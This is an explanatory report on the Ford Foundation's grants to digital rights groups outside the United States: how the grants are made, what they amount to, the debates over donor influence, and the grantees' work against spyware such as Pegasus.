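# The Ford Foundation's international digital rights and internet freedom grantees

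## How Ford funds digital rights groups outside the United States

The Ford Foundation is a private grantmaking foundation in New York. Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, started it in 1936 with $25,000. It later sold its stake in the Ford Motor Company and is now independent of it. Lake (2026) reported in *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* that the foundation had ten overseas offices and more than 2,300 grantees, and expected to award about $700 million in grants in 2027. A small part of its giving goes to groups outside the United States that work on digital rights, which are human rights such as privacy, free expression and equal treatment as they apply to digital technology.

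Some of these groups lobby legislators over data protection law or go to court. Others work much like an emergency service for activists and journalists, looking for spyware (software that secretly takes data from a phone or computer), gathering intelligence on attacks and helping people protect themselves. A few build internet infrastructure for communities that have none. Derechos Digitales in Chile, one of Ford's long-standing grantees, works on surveillance across Latin America. The Mott Foundation, another US funder, describes the problem there in its *General Purposes* grant record as states expanding their use of spyware, facial recognition and social media monitoring without adequate legal safeguards.

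### From the 1990s to the Technology and Society programme

Ford was an early funder in this field. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups that promote the internet as a tool for social justice, says it first received Ford support in 1997. It lists programme support until 2000, general support for management systems and programmes in 2001 and 2002, and then several years of grants for advocacy on communication rights and internet policy. It lists no Ford support from 2009 to 2013. In 2014 Ford began funding projects on local action for internet rights and on feminist organising online, and in 2017 it returned to core support, for two years of policy advocacy. APC's list is good evidence of a long relationship, but it does not include the amounts Ford gave.

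Ford also backed Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto group that investigates spyware and online censorship, when it was founded in 2001. Access Now, which campaigns worldwide against internet shutdowns and surveillance, dates its first payment from Ford to October 2011.

Up to this point the grants were one of dozens of lines of work at Ford. Darren Walker, who became president in 2013, reorganised the foundation around inequality and by 2015 was cutting its 35 initiatives to 15. Nonprofit Quarterly listed "Internet freedom", an older name for work against online censorship, shutdowns and surveillance, among the themes he kept. Ford later ran this work as its Technology and Society programme, which also covered biased algorithms, broadband access and the maintenance of software the internet depends on.

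### The routes the money takes

In practice, a digital rights group gets a Ford grant because someone on the foundation's staff wants to fund it. Ford takes no unsolicited proposals by mail, email or phone, and had no open calls on 11 November 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Ford Foundation Sets a 50% Floor for Multiyear General Operating Support* (2026). The president and senior staff approve individual grants, about 1,400 a year according to the Ford Foundation's *Board of Trustees* page, while the trustees approve the budget and help design strategy.

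For most of the past decade, such a grant would usually have come from Technology and Society, a programme Ford ran from New York. The Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy* for the programme gives an annual budget of $14 million, an international figure of $7 million, and 118 grantees. The $7 million is probably half of the $14 million, though Ford does not say so. The figures are undated. The only date near them is 2020–2022, given for a $50 million fund for training technologists to work in the public interest, so they probably describe the early 2020s and are a poor guide to spending in 2026. Ford as a whole was giving away more than $600 million a year in 2019, according to Lake. The programme's budget would have been about 2 percent of that, and its international half about 1 percent.

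Ford's regional offices are another possible source. The site menu on the Ford Foundation's *Grants Database* page lists ten regions outside the United States:

- in Latin America, the Andean region, Brazil, and Mexico and Central America;
- in Africa and the Middle East, East Africa, Southern Africa, West Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa;
- in Asia, China, Indonesia, and India with Nepal and Sri Lanka.

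Ford's offices abroad once had more freedom to set their own strategies. In 2018 and 2019, Ford went through a process meant to unify their work through global strategies, according to a teaching case by the Evaluation Roundtable (2025). Grants these offices have made since then may therefore reflect plans shared with New York.

Until 2025, BUILD (Building Institutions and Networks) was Ford's most generous way of funding digital rights groups. It combined general support, which recipients could spend on anything within their mission, with money for strengthening the organisation itself. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025) reported that a typical grant lasted five years and was worth between $2 million and more than $10 million. Digital rights groups seem to have received less. Ford's figures for its Technology and Society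 programme include a BUILD budget of $38 million for 27 grantees, or about $1.4 million each. If Ford spread that $38 million over five years, it added more than 50% to what the programme spent from its own budget.

Ford funds some groups indirectly, through intermediaries. It gives some organisations money to pass on to smaller ones, a practice known as regranting. It also sets up or joins pooled funds, which combine money from several donors and choose recipients under their own procedures. Ford set up one such fund, the Spyware Accountability Initiative, to which Luminate, another funder, has contributed. A search of Ford's database for direct grants will tend to miss these indirect recipients.

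### Reading a grant record

Ford publishes its grants in an online database, where several of the fields are easy to misread. In the entry for Access Now, *General support to defend and extend digital rights of people and communities*, the line stating the grant's purpose includes "core support for its international policy team". Part of the money is therefore general, and part has a named use. Ford's term "core support" does not always mean that the recipient may spend the money as it likes.

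Ford's grant to Access Now totals $450,000, the same amount Ford originally approved in April 2024, so Ford had not added to it afterwards. Ford often does increase its grants. For example, two later increases raised a Brazilian grantee's award from $203,000 to $353,000. The Access Now grant ran from May 2024 to April 2026, so it was worth $225,000 a year. Access Now's own funding list shows it as two payments of $225,000, so adding that list to Ford's would count the same money twice.

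The grant type is "Regular", which here means only that it was not a BUILD grant. Both general support and project support (money for a named piece of work) can be "Regular", and only the purpose line shows which kind a grant is. The entry lists the topic as technology and the benefiting location as worldwide. It does not identify the office that made the grant, and calculating the grant's share of Access Now's income would require the group's accounts.

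### Grants in Latin America

Ford's records for Chile and Brazil show how such support can grow. The fullest series of grants went to a group, almost certainly Derechos Digitales, whose formal name begins "Non-Governmental Organization of Development Defense and Promotion". The first grant, for $70,000, was *To develop a program of research, advocacy, public campaigning, and capacity building* on privacy and surveillance. A year later Ford made a larger grant for the same programme. In 2017 the group received a BUILD grant, *General support for the development, defense and promotion of human rights*. While that grant was still running, and within five years of the first, the group became an intermediary when Ford paid it *To implement a collaborative rapid response fund for advocacy, public campaigning* and litigation across the region. Ford later renewed this funding as *Core support for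 the Rapid Response Fund on Digital Rights*.

Ford's first Brazilian grant was for research and advocacy on personal data protection and privacy, and for a toolkit on using mobile phones safely. Ford later paid a company, Data Privacy Brazil Ltd., to expand public defenders' capacity and engagement in personal data protection. It then gave the similarly named research association general support to expand Brazilian institutions' domestic and international engagement on the subject, followed by general and project support to strengthen the association itself. The Brazilian Consumer Defense Institute, a consumer group, received general support to seek universal internet access, protect consumers' privacy and defend competition in digital markets.

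| Grantee | Amount | Period | Type | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundação de Apoio à Faculdade de Educação, Brazil | $200,000 | Sept 2014 – Apr 2017 | Regular | Data protection research |
| Derechos Digitales, Chile | $70,000 | June 2015 – July 2016 | Regular | Privacy and surveillance project |
| Derechos Digitales | $200,000 | July 2016 – Oct 2018 | Regular | Privacy and surveillance project |
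| Derechos Digitales | $1,000,000 | Sept 2017 – Jan 2022 | BUILD | General support and strengthening |
| Derechos Digitales | $300,000 | Apr 2020 – Mar 2022 | Regular | Starting the rapid response fund |
| Derechos Digitales | $354,000 | Mar 2022 – Dec 2024 | Regular | Continuing the fund |
| Data Privacy Brazil Ltd. | $200,000 | Apr 2020 – Mar 2022 | Regular | Work with public defenders |
| Brazilian Consumer Defense Institute | $300,000 | Mar 2021 – Aug 2022 | Regular | General support |
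| Associação Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa | $353,000 | Apr 2022 – Mar 2025 | Regular | General support |
| Associação Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa | $255,000 | Apr 2025 – Mar 2026 | BUILD | General and project support |

These ten grants total about $3.2 million over eleven and a half years, of which Derechos Digitales received $1.9 million. The two BUILD grants differ considerably from the programme's advertised model. One was for $1 million, half the usual minimum, and the other lasted one year.

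Ford's grant records don't show whether the money came from New York or from a regional office, so any claim that its Brazilian or Andean office chose these groups is a guess. Several records have a heading for the funding office with nothing under it, and the rest have no such heading. The benefiting location doesn't identify the office either. Ford gives it as North America for the two early Derechos Digitales projects, whose stated subject is Latin America, and as "Worldwide" for the BUILD grant.

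### The Digital Resilience Network

On 10 October 2023, at a side event of the United Nations Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, Ford launched the Global Network for Social Justice and Digital Resilience with $15 million in seed funding. Civil society groups in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East face spyware, internet shutdowns and disinformation, but the technical specialists who can help them have mostly worked in richer countries. The network pays organisations in or near the affected regions to provide that help and to teach one another.

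The Ford Foundation (2023) named ten first members:

- in Latin America, Derechos Digitales in Chile, SocialTIC in Mexico, Fundación Acceso in Costa Rica, and Núcleo de Pesquisa, Estudos e Formação in Brazil;
- in Africa, the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA) in Uganda, and Co-Creation Hub in Nigeria;
- in Asia and the Middle East, Social Media Exchange (SMEX) in Lebanon and the Centre for Internet & Society in India;
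- elsewhere, Citizen Lab in Canada and The Engine Room, which works globally.

In its announcement, Ford describes the ten groups as "Global South-led", using "Global South" to mean the four regions above. Eight fit this description, and a laboratory in Toronto is one of the two exceptions.

An independent board of seven civil society funders and digital specialists manages the network and selects its grantees, as Inside Philanthropy's *Ford Launches Global Network to Help Social Justice Groups Manage Risks* (2023) explained. That puts some distance between Ford and the choice of recipients, though perhaps less at the start, since Ford announced the first ten on launch day without explaining who had picked them. Devex's *A Ford-backed network is helping civil society resist online threats* also described the network as distributing grants to at least ten organisations. An even split of the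 $15 million would give each of the ten $1.5 million, more than the average BUILD grant in Technology and Society, but Ford did not say how much each member would receive or how many years the money should last.

### The end of BUILD and the change of president

In July 2025 the Ford Foundation (2025) announced that Heather Gerken, then dean of Yale Law School and a constitutional law specialist, would succeed Walker. Gerken took over on 3 November. Around the same time Ford indicated that BUILD would not offer another round of grants.

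BUILD began in 2015 with a commitment of $1 billion over five years, and Ford committed a second billion in 2021. It reached 574 organisations in 47 countries, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Walker gave two reasons for ending it. He wanted to leave Gerken free to design whatever came next, and he said BUILD had achieved its aim. When he arrived, 20 percent of Ford's grants were general support, and he said the figure was 80 percent by the end.

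Ford's decision to end BUILD puzzled outsiders. Ford had commissioned several independent evaluations of the programme, with good results, and the consultant Kris Putnam-Walkerly asked why a foundation would drop a programme that it said was working. A nonprofit leader interviewed for Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over but its influence isn't* complained that Ford had time to reflect while its grantees had bills due now. Ford did promise to honour existing agreements, including $130 million still to be paid through 2026, and to help grantees through the transition, some with a grant from another programme and others with a final grant. Some grantees may still find the transition hard. An evaluation by the consultancy NIRAS, which Nonprofit Brief summarises, found that some earlier BUILD grantees struggled to keep up their improvements after the first grant ended, especially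 without more money from Ford.

A year later, in November 2026, Ford brought back part of the idea as a general rule. It committed at least half of its annual programme grantmaking budget to general support lasting three to five years. From 2028 it will also spend 5 percent of the programme budget on strengthening organisations, which it calls an eightfold increase in dedicated funding for this purpose. On a budget of $700 million, that would be about $35 million a year. Some of it will go to outside providers of services such as legal help and digital security, which is similar to the work members of the Digital Resilience Network already do.

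It is hard to tell whether the 50 percent floor is an improvement, because Walker's 80 percent included flexible grants of any length, while the floor covers only grants that are both flexible and multiyear. The floor also applies to the budget as a whole, so Ford could give a digital rights group a one-year project grant in 2027 without breaking its promise. Ford has not said when the floor takes effect.

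### Technology and the overseas offices after 2026

The larger uncertainty is whether digital rights will keep its own programme. On 22 October 2026 Gerken announced a new strategy built around democracy, with seven funding areas, none of which mentions technology in its name: racial justice, gender equality, global cooperation, safety and justice, inclusive economies, democratic governance and the rule of law, and "information as a public good".

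Of Ford's seven areas, information as a public good is the closest match for digital rights work. Luttig (2026), a former federal judge, describes the area's aim in an admiring post, *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America's Call*, as an information and media environment that strengthens democracy. Work on the rules for online platforms would fit there fairly easily. Work on spyware and data protection fits less well. It might end up under the rule of law, which in Ford's wording includes civil liberties, or under safety and justice, or it might be left out. This is conjecture until Ford publishes its strategies for the seven areas, which it plans to do in stages during 2027.

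In January 2027, the staff will move into three temporary units, which will manage existing grants and prepare new ones. Some programmes will close. Ford officials would not specify which grantees could lose their funding, and Nick Turner, the executive vice president for programmes, called it "too early to say" (Pollard, 2026, *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*).

There is even less information about Ford's offices abroad. Ford had ten in 2023 and still had ten in October 2026. Gerken travelled to Indonesia, Colombia, Brazil and South Africa during the first year in the job, and the foundation has posted summaries of each trip. They focus on climate justice, civic space, racism and human rights, and mention neither digital rights nor any plan to open, close or merge an office. The timing is awkward for Access Now and Data Privacy Brasil, because the grants described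 above ran out in the spring of 2026, before Ford had decided whether or where work like theirs belongs in its new structure.

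## The arguments for and against this funding

Ford kept funding Access Now while drawing up its new strategy. Access Now's *Funding* page lists $385,000 from Ford in January and February 2026 for its programmes, its helpline for people under digital attack and its conference, RightsCon.

Ford and its grantees argue that groups that hold governments and technology companies to account need funding that comes from neither. Some governments object that foreign foundations use grants to buy influence over domestic law. Other critics largely share the grantees' goals but object that donors in rich countries end up deciding what groups elsewhere work on.

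### Independence from governments and companies

Digital rights groups need foundation money because they have few other sources of income. A group can hardly rely on an interior ministry for its salaries while suing it over phone tapping, or on Meta while campaigning against it, and public donations rarely make up the difference. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of more than 60 organisations, also receives Ford funding. Individual donors provide 2 percent of its income, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

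In *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability*, Access Now calls independence "our most cherished attribute". It tells funders before accepting their money that they cannot influence its policy positions, campaigns or technical expertise. It refuses US government money because of the potential risks to the people it tries to help.

Recent events have strengthened this argument. The Trump administration eliminated the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had been one of the largest funders of digital rights work, according to *What the RightsCon Cancellation Means for Digital Rights* by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The centre also says that Meta and X retreated from earlier commitments on safety and accurate information because of the administration's preferences. A group that depended on funding from USAID or these companies would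 have been highly vulnerable.

But Access Now doesn't follow the argument strictly. Between 2010 and 2021, 53 percent of its money came from development agencies, 27 percent from foundations and 17 percent from companies. It refuses money from one government but accepts it from many others. Its approach is closer to spreading the risk, so that no single funder can do too much damage by leaving. Ford's money helps with that, though it isn't especially secure either, now that BUILD has ended and a reorganisation is under way.

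### Influence over domestic law

One Mexican grant shows why governments object. In October 2017 the Ford Foundation approved money for the Digital Rights Defense Network (R3D), partly "to promote strong net neutrality protections in Mexico". Ford later increased the grant, bringing the total to $350,000 over a little more than four years. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and whether to require it is a question for Mexican legislators and regulators. Ford's trustees are not accountable to Mexican voters, and Mexicans who preferred weaker rules had no say in the grant.

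The record proves only that Ford paid for the attempt. Foreign companies, including AT&T of the United States and Telefónica of Spain, also had a stake in the rules because they ran mobile networks in Mexico at the time. If the problem is foreign money in a national debate, a ban on foundation grants would address only part of it.

In April 2015 India's Home Ministry, citing national interest and security, began requiring banks to get its approval before passing a Ford grant to an Indian recipient. The state government of Gujarat had accused Ford of interfering in India's internal affairs by funding organisations run by Teesta Setalvad, an activist who had pursued court cases over the 2002 riots in the state. The ministry lifted the restriction in March 2016, after Ford agreed to register under India's foreign exchange law.

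That settlement dealt with Ford's legal status but did not test the charge of interference. For almost a year, the Indian government could veto money for its critics, which is the danger the grantees describe. In 2020 India amended its law on foreign contributions to stop recipients from passing foreign money on to other organisations. As a result, Ford cannot fund the kind of regranting in India that it has funded in Latin America.

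Ford has come under pressure at home too. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify large organisations to investigate over their diversity programmes, including foundations with at least $500 million in assets. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the tax on the investment income of the largest foundations, including Ford, from 1.39 to 10 percent, but the Senate dropped the increase. In September, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Vice President J. D. Vance attacked Ford and the Open Society Foundations for enjoying tax privileges while, he said, funding a left-wing magazine. Later that month Trump signed a memorandum on political violence that directed investigators to look at funders as well as perpetrators.

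These measures affect digital rights work abroad, even though none was aimed at it. A foundation that pays more tax or spends more on lawyers has less to give away. In 2025 the board and managers of EDRi, a grantee, took a refresher course on complying with US donors' requirements. EDRi lists such compliance among the ways it dealt with the most immediate threats to its funding.

### The cancellation of RightsCon 2026

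RightsCon brings together activists, officials and companies from around the world. Access Now planned to hold the 2026 conference in Lusaka, Zambia, in early May, with $50,000 in sponsorship from Ford. It expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online, for over 500 sessions. The Zambian government stopped the conference a week before it was due to open.

Officially, Zambia postponed the event. The Ministry of Technology and Science wrote in a letter of 29 April that it needed "comprehensive disclosure of critical information" about the discussion themes, to ensure "full alignment with Zambia's national values and broader public interest considerations". Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026), which quotes the letter, gives a very different explanation.

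According to Access Now, the ministry phoned on 27 April, the day after a government press release had endorsed the conference. The caller said Chinese diplomats were pressuring Zambia because Taiwanese participants planned to attend. RightsCon 2025 had taken place in Taipei, with some sponsorship from Taiwan's digital ministry. Participants soon reported that immigration officers were telling new arrivals the event was off. State media announced the postponement on the evening of 28 April, and Access Now received the ministry's letter over WhatsApp the next day. Several informal sources then told Access Now that the conference could go ahead if it moderated certain topics and excluded some communities, including the Taiwanese, from in-person and online sessions. Access Now refused and cancelled the online conference as well.

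The two explanations are compatible, because a government that wanted to keep Taiwanese speakers out could easily cite concerns about themes and national values. The evidence for Chinese pressure is a phone call and informal messages, all reported by Access Now, and neither China nor Taiwan appears in the passages it quotes from the letter. Zambia's explanation also has a weakness, because Access Now had been visiting since 2024, had signed an agreement with the ministry and says it had briefed officials on the programme throughout. It is hard to see why the officials needed basic information about the themes a week before the opening.

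Neither explanation involves the conference's funding. Access Now's *RightsCon Funding Policy* forbids it to promise sponsors speaking roles or places in the programme, and nothing about what happened in Lusaka suggests that Ford or any other sponsor tried to get one. A state applied the pressure to change who could speak and about what. That pressure may also have endangered the Zambian activists who helped organise the event. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warned that they were now extremely vulnerable.

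### Who sets the agenda

The Indian writer Arundhati Roy criticised Ford by name in her 2012 essay *Capitalism: A Ghost Story*. She called NGOs that depend on companies or foundations "global finance's way of buying into resistance movements", and compared their funders to shareholders who buy into a company to control it from within. Issa Shivji, a Tanzanian legal scholar, argued in *Silences in NGO Discourse* (2007) that African NGOs that depend on donor money end up answering to donors.

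Both were writing about NGOs in general. Applying Roy's charge of deliberate control to digital rights groups would require evidence from those groups, but a milder version easily applies to them. A donor can influence groups without giving orders by funding those whose plans it already likes, since the others will shrink or change their plans.

Access Now concedes part of this. It says that money flowing from the global north to the south "can perpetuate existing power imbalances", and that it would rather have its Costa Rica office funded from Central America than by a Scandinavian government or a US foundation. It also says that it does not "engage in donor-led programming" and won't change its priorities to suit funders, unless their interests overlap with its own. That exception is reasonable, but the milder criticism applies to it, because a donor that funds only the priorities it shares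 with a group still affects which of the group's priorities get done.

The hope of future funding can also influence how grantees behave. Participants in a workshop described in OpenGlobalRights' *How to grapple with undue funder influence* wanted guidelines to prevent this. They also suggested that non-profits offer funders one general annual report instead of a report for each programme, and leave decisions about reporting to community leaders.

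EDRi has responded by questioning its own position. *Network Strategy 2025 → 2030* (EDRi, 2025) promises to reflect on the network's role and power, and adopts "decolonial principles" as one way to understand threats to digital rights. When members approved the strategy, EDRi (2025) said it would remain a European network but wanted to amplify movements from the "Global Majority", a term that overlaps heavily with Ford's "Global South". In December 2025, EDRi's new executive director became Amber Sinha, who had previously run the Centre for Internet & Society in India, one of the first members of Ford's Digital Resilience Network.

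This is a serious reply to the charge that European groups speak for everyone else, but a weaker one on money, since the strategy's published highlights do not mention donors. EDRi's own regranting in 2025 shows how earmarked funding can skew an agenda. Two European funders, Stiftung Mercator and Civitates, provided more than €100,000, which eight members shared for work on holding platforms to account. EDRi used its unrestricted money for needs such as running costs and staff welfare. Fourteen members or partners applied for these grants, and six received between €6,000 and €10,000 each, for a total of at most €60,000.

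Another answer is to let groups in the region choose the recipients. Derechos Digitales (2026), the annual report of the Chilean grantee, argues for flexible grants from funds that understand local conditions and respect what communities want. The group's rapid response fund supported 98 organisations in its first five years. But demand far exceeds the money. In 2025 the fund received 77 applications and made 16 grants, while the group's second fund, which has an annual call, received 118 and made nine.

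### How much of the grantees' income comes from Ford

Ford's power over a grantee depends partly on how much losing Ford's money would harm the grantee. The figures below for Access Now are the sum of every payment on its public list for 2025. The others come from annual reports, and EDRi's figures for the earlier year are from its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

| Grantee and year | Income | From Ford | Ford's share |
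|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now, 2025 | $15,698,260 | $475,000 | 3.0% |
| EDRi, 2024 | €2,148,620 | €169,254 | 7.9% |
| EDRi, 2025 | €2,467,057 | €154,839 | 6.3% |
| Derechos Digitales, 2025 | CLP 1,026,775,532 (about $1.1 million) | No figure | Unknown |

Access Now could lose Ford's funding without great difficulty. Sweden's development agency, Sida, gave it nearly $3.2 million in 2025, or 20 percent of its total funding, and nine governments together provided 54 percent. Meta and Apple together gave $615,000, more than Ford. Some of these payments, including Sweden's, were partly for Access Now to pass on to other groups, but even if they are excluded entirely, Ford's share would be under 4 percent.

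Ford matters more to EDRi, where it was the fourth-largest foundation donor in 2025. But EDRi ended that year with reserves of €891,000, more than five times what Ford had given it, so a threat from Ford to withdraw would put only limited pressure on it.

Dependence is probably higher in Latin America, though the evidence is patchy. Derechos Digitales publishes its revenue and names its donors, but the text of its report does not list how much each gave. Ford's grant records show that the group held two Ford grants at once from April 2020 to January 2022, together worth about $380,000 a year if Ford spread them evenly. That would be about a third of the group's 2025 revenue, but its revenue at the time may have been quite different, so the comparison indicates the scale of Ford's support rather than its actual share.

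The rapid response fund looks even more dependent on Ford. Ford's two grants for it came to $654,000, and the fund gave out a little over $750,000 in its first five years. Some of Ford's money may have covered staff and running costs, so Ford did not necessarily supply most of the grants. But Ford's last grant for the fund ended in December 2024, and in 2025 the fund gave out just over $90,000, down from an average of about $150,000 a year, though other donors may also have cut back.

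The Brazilian think tank InternetLab names only two sources of institutional funding for 2025, Ford and Luminate, alongside a longer list of project funders. It does not give amounts, but losing either source would presumably harm it seriously.

### What the shares leave out

A funder that provides a small share of a group's income can still provide a large share of the money for one activity. Ford provided 16 to 18 percent of the money earmarked for the Digital Security Helpline in Access Now's 2025 list, depending on how one counts two payments that also sponsored RightsCon. Meta provided more than 20 percent. If Ford wanted to influence Access Now, it would have more leverage over the helpline than over the organisation as a whole.

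The type of grant also matters, because general support gives a donor less control than project support. Access Now labels only about $3.4 million of its 2025 total, or 21 percent, as "core organizational support", and none of that came from Ford. The labels are not a perfect guide, because Access Now lists as programme support a payment from a grant that Ford calls general support. Three funders, Open Society, Luminate and the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund, supplied 85 percent of the core money. They constrain Access Now's daily work less than a project funder would, but losing them would hurt it more. Even a flexible grant can be meant for a particular purpose, as the Mexican BUILD grant for net neutrality was.

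Looking at donors separately also hides what they have in common. Ford, Open Society and Luminate all fund both Access Now and EDRi, and together they gave Access Now $3.1 million in 2025, almost as much as Sweden did. If all three lost interest in a subject at the same time, the effect would be much greater than Ford's 3 percent suggests. This could happen without any coordination, because foundations read the same reports and hire from the same pool of people.

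Pooled funds also make Ford's share of a grantee's income harder to measure. Ford has contributed to the European AI & Society Fund, which gave EDRi €128,434 in 2025. Counting that whole grant as Ford's money, which certainly overstates Ford's contribution, would raise Ford's share of EDRi's income from 6.3 to 11.5 percent.

### The grantees' rules on accepting money

Access Now refuses money that would put its staff, partners or communities at risk, damage its relationships or reputation, or compromise its independence. It counts any funding that may influence its priorities, policy positions or "regions of focus" as compromising its independence. It sets no limit on how much one donor may give. Applying these rules takes a lot of judgement. In 2025, for example, Luminate gave Access Now $300,000 specifically for work in Europe. Such a grant is harmless if Access Now would have done the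 same work anyway, but an outsider can't check that.

EDRi's *Fundraising Policy* is more exact, at least about companies. Companies together may provide no more than 30 percent of the yearly budget, and no single company may give more than 7.5 percent of the previous year's income unless the board agrees. EDRi accepts only money it can disclose. It takes EU money only for its core activities or for projects it started, and applies a similar rule to company-funded projects. Donors must also be "legally operating" in the European Union. It is unclear how this applies to Ford, since none of its overseas offices is in Europe.

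Vodafone Germany gave EDRi €250,000 in 2025. Under EDRi's limit on funding from single companies, the donation needed the board's approval because it equaled 11.6 percent of EDRi's income the year before. The limit is meant for donors like Vodafone, which is a telecoms operator, because EDRi works on net neutrality.

Neither group caps what a foundation may give. If EDRi applied its 7.5 percent limit to foundations too, Ford's 2025 contribution would fall just under it, at 7.2 percent of the previous year's income, while the contributions of EDRi's three largest foundation donors would exceed it.

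## What the grantees achieved on surveillance, data protection and platforms

Ford supplies only a small share of most grantees' income, so it can claim only a small share of the credit for what they achieve. Their achievements can also be hard to establish. The evidence is strongest for work on spyware, because infections leave traces on a phone that a second laboratory can check. It is weaker for data protection and weakest for online platforms.

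### How the Digital Security Helpline handles a suspected infection

Access Now's Digital Security Helpline gives free technical help around the clock to activists, independent journalists and other members of civil society. Some spyware cases reach it through Apple, which warns customers when it detects a possible attack and refers those in civil society to the Helpline. Apple doesn't tell them who attacked them or what spyware the attackers used. Access Now advises anyone who gets a warning to update the phone, turn on Apple's Lockdown Mode and make a backup. It advises against erasing the device, because that could destroy evidence and might not prevent another infection.

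The Helpline's director, Mohammed Al-Maskati, described the next steps to Surfshark, a company that sells internet privacy software. Staff reply within two hours to ask for details, then verify that the person belongs to civil society and that the Helpline can help. Without the identity check, an impostor could use the Helpline to get into someone else's account. If the case goes ahead, analysts look for traces of spyware. The attack may have happened months before Apple's warning, so they often have to reconstruct it rather than stop it. Even if they identify the spyware, they may not be able to tell which government used it, because manufacturers design their products to hide this.

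The Helpline received more than 4,000 requests in 2024, its latest annual figure. The total for 2023 was 3,709, according to Access Now's *Visualizing the Digital Security Helpline's recent impact*, and 82 percent of those concerned incidents or emergencies already under way. Many requests are unrelated to spyware, such as those from people whose accounts have been hacked or who need to secure the accounts of a colleague the police have arrested.

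Demand has probably grown since. In August 2026, after Apple sent an unusually large wave of warnings, Al-Maskati reported a record number of requests. Israel Hayom (2026) put the number at 30 to 40 percent above what usually follows such a wave.

The Helpline has only 25 staff, Al-Maskati told Kriesel in *Digital security for dangerous times*. At the 2024 level, that is about 160 requests per person a year, and preventive work with one organisation can take six or seven months. At least six other help desks disappeared after the US government cut its foreign funding, and some passed their open cases to Access Now. The cuts have affected Access Now indirectly, as its own funders spread their budgets over more groups, and it has frozen hiring.

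Ford provided roughly a sixth of the money earmarked for the Helpline in 2025, so it helps keep the service running. But the caseload figures all come from Access Now, and they measure demand, not how many people the Helpline protected or had to turn away. Al-Maskati said that during protests and an internet shutdown in one country, requests reached 50,000 at one time, far more than his team could vet.

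### The El Faro investigation

One Helpline case reached a US court. In 2021 Salvadoran journalists who suspected someone was spying on them asked the Helpline to check their phones. Access Now and Citizen Lab found traces of Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Pegasus can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything.

In January 2022, the two Ford grantees reported that they had confirmed spyware infections on the phones of 35 journalists and members of civil society, many of them at El Faro, an independent news outlet. Amnesty International's Security Lab checked a sample of the evidence and reached the same conclusion.

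Another organisation, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sued NSO in California in November 2022 on behalf of Carlos Dada of El Faro and his colleagues. The institute counted at least 226 uses of Pegasus against them between June 2020 and November 2021 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). The attacks became more frequent in the days before El Faro published major investigations. The journalists wanted the court to make NSO delete the information it had collected and name the client who had ordered the surveillance.

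Four years after suing, the journalists have neither the client's name nor a ruling on whether NSO broke the law. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, ruling that it was "entirely foreign" and did not belong in a California court. The journalists argued that it did belong there because the attacks had used infrastructure in California, and an appeals court sent the case back to be reconsidered. On 30 September 2026 the district court dismissed it again, this time because the journalists had not shown that the court had jurisdiction. The Knight First Amendment Institute plans to appeal, according to its *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

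Ford contributed to this indirectly, by backing Access Now and Citizen Lab, the groups that found the infections, long before 2021. The Access Now grant described earlier began only in 2024. The Knight Institute had already filed the suit when it received money from a spyware fund that Ford set up.

Such investigations can also start with a local group instead of the Helpline. In Serbia, the SHARE Foundation documented at least 14 people who had received Apple's warnings, including students and an opposition member of parliament. Citizen Lab worked with SHARE on the forensic analysis and reported one confirmed infection in *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist*. It was still investigating the other cases at the time. Citizen Lab considers an Apple warning strong evidence that someone targeted a phone, and tells recipients to assume the attack succeeded until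 an expert has checked the phone.

### Other action against the spyware trade

Axios' *Apple, Okta and others help human rights groups fight spyware* (2024) credited journalists and security researchers with bringing about US sanctions, trade blacklists and travel restrictions against spyware vendors. This is outside support for the claim that investigations change policy, but it applies to the whole field, including many people Ford has never funded.

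In August 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Bahrain could not claim immunity from a suit by exiled dissidents over spyware (Pundyk, 2026, *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*). Bill Marczak, a researcher at the grantee Citizen Lab, had given expert evidence for the dissidents at an earlier stage of the case. The dissidents must still prove their claims.

Most of the credit for the best-known victory over NSO belongs to WhatsApp, a company owned by Meta. WhatsApp sued over attacks on 1,400 of its users in 2019, and Citizen Lab helped it identify the activists and journalists among them. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. That October the judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but found the punitive damages excessive, according to *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025).

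The injunction has proved hard to enforce. WhatsApp accused NSO of new attacks and asked the judge to hold NSO in contempt, but the judge refused in October 2026. WhatsApp had chosen to limit the detail in its evidence, and the judge did not find the evidence it submitted "clear and convincing", Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*.

Access Now has also tried to put pressure on investors. In September 2026 it wrote to four pension funds about their investment in AE Industrial Partners, which had bought the spyware maker Paragon Solutions in 2024. The letters would count as a result only if the funds changed their investments.

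### The Spyware Accountability Initiative

Most of the money for Ford's largest effort on spyware comes from other donors. In November 2021 Apple promised $10 million for groups working on cybersecurity, and in July 2022 it announced that the money would go to the Dignity and Justice Fund, a pooled fund that Ford had established. Apple also promised any damages it won from its lawsuit against NSO, according to Beasley (2022), in *Apple partners with Ford Foundation to protect NGOs from spyware*. Apple dropped the lawsuit in 2024 without winning any damages.

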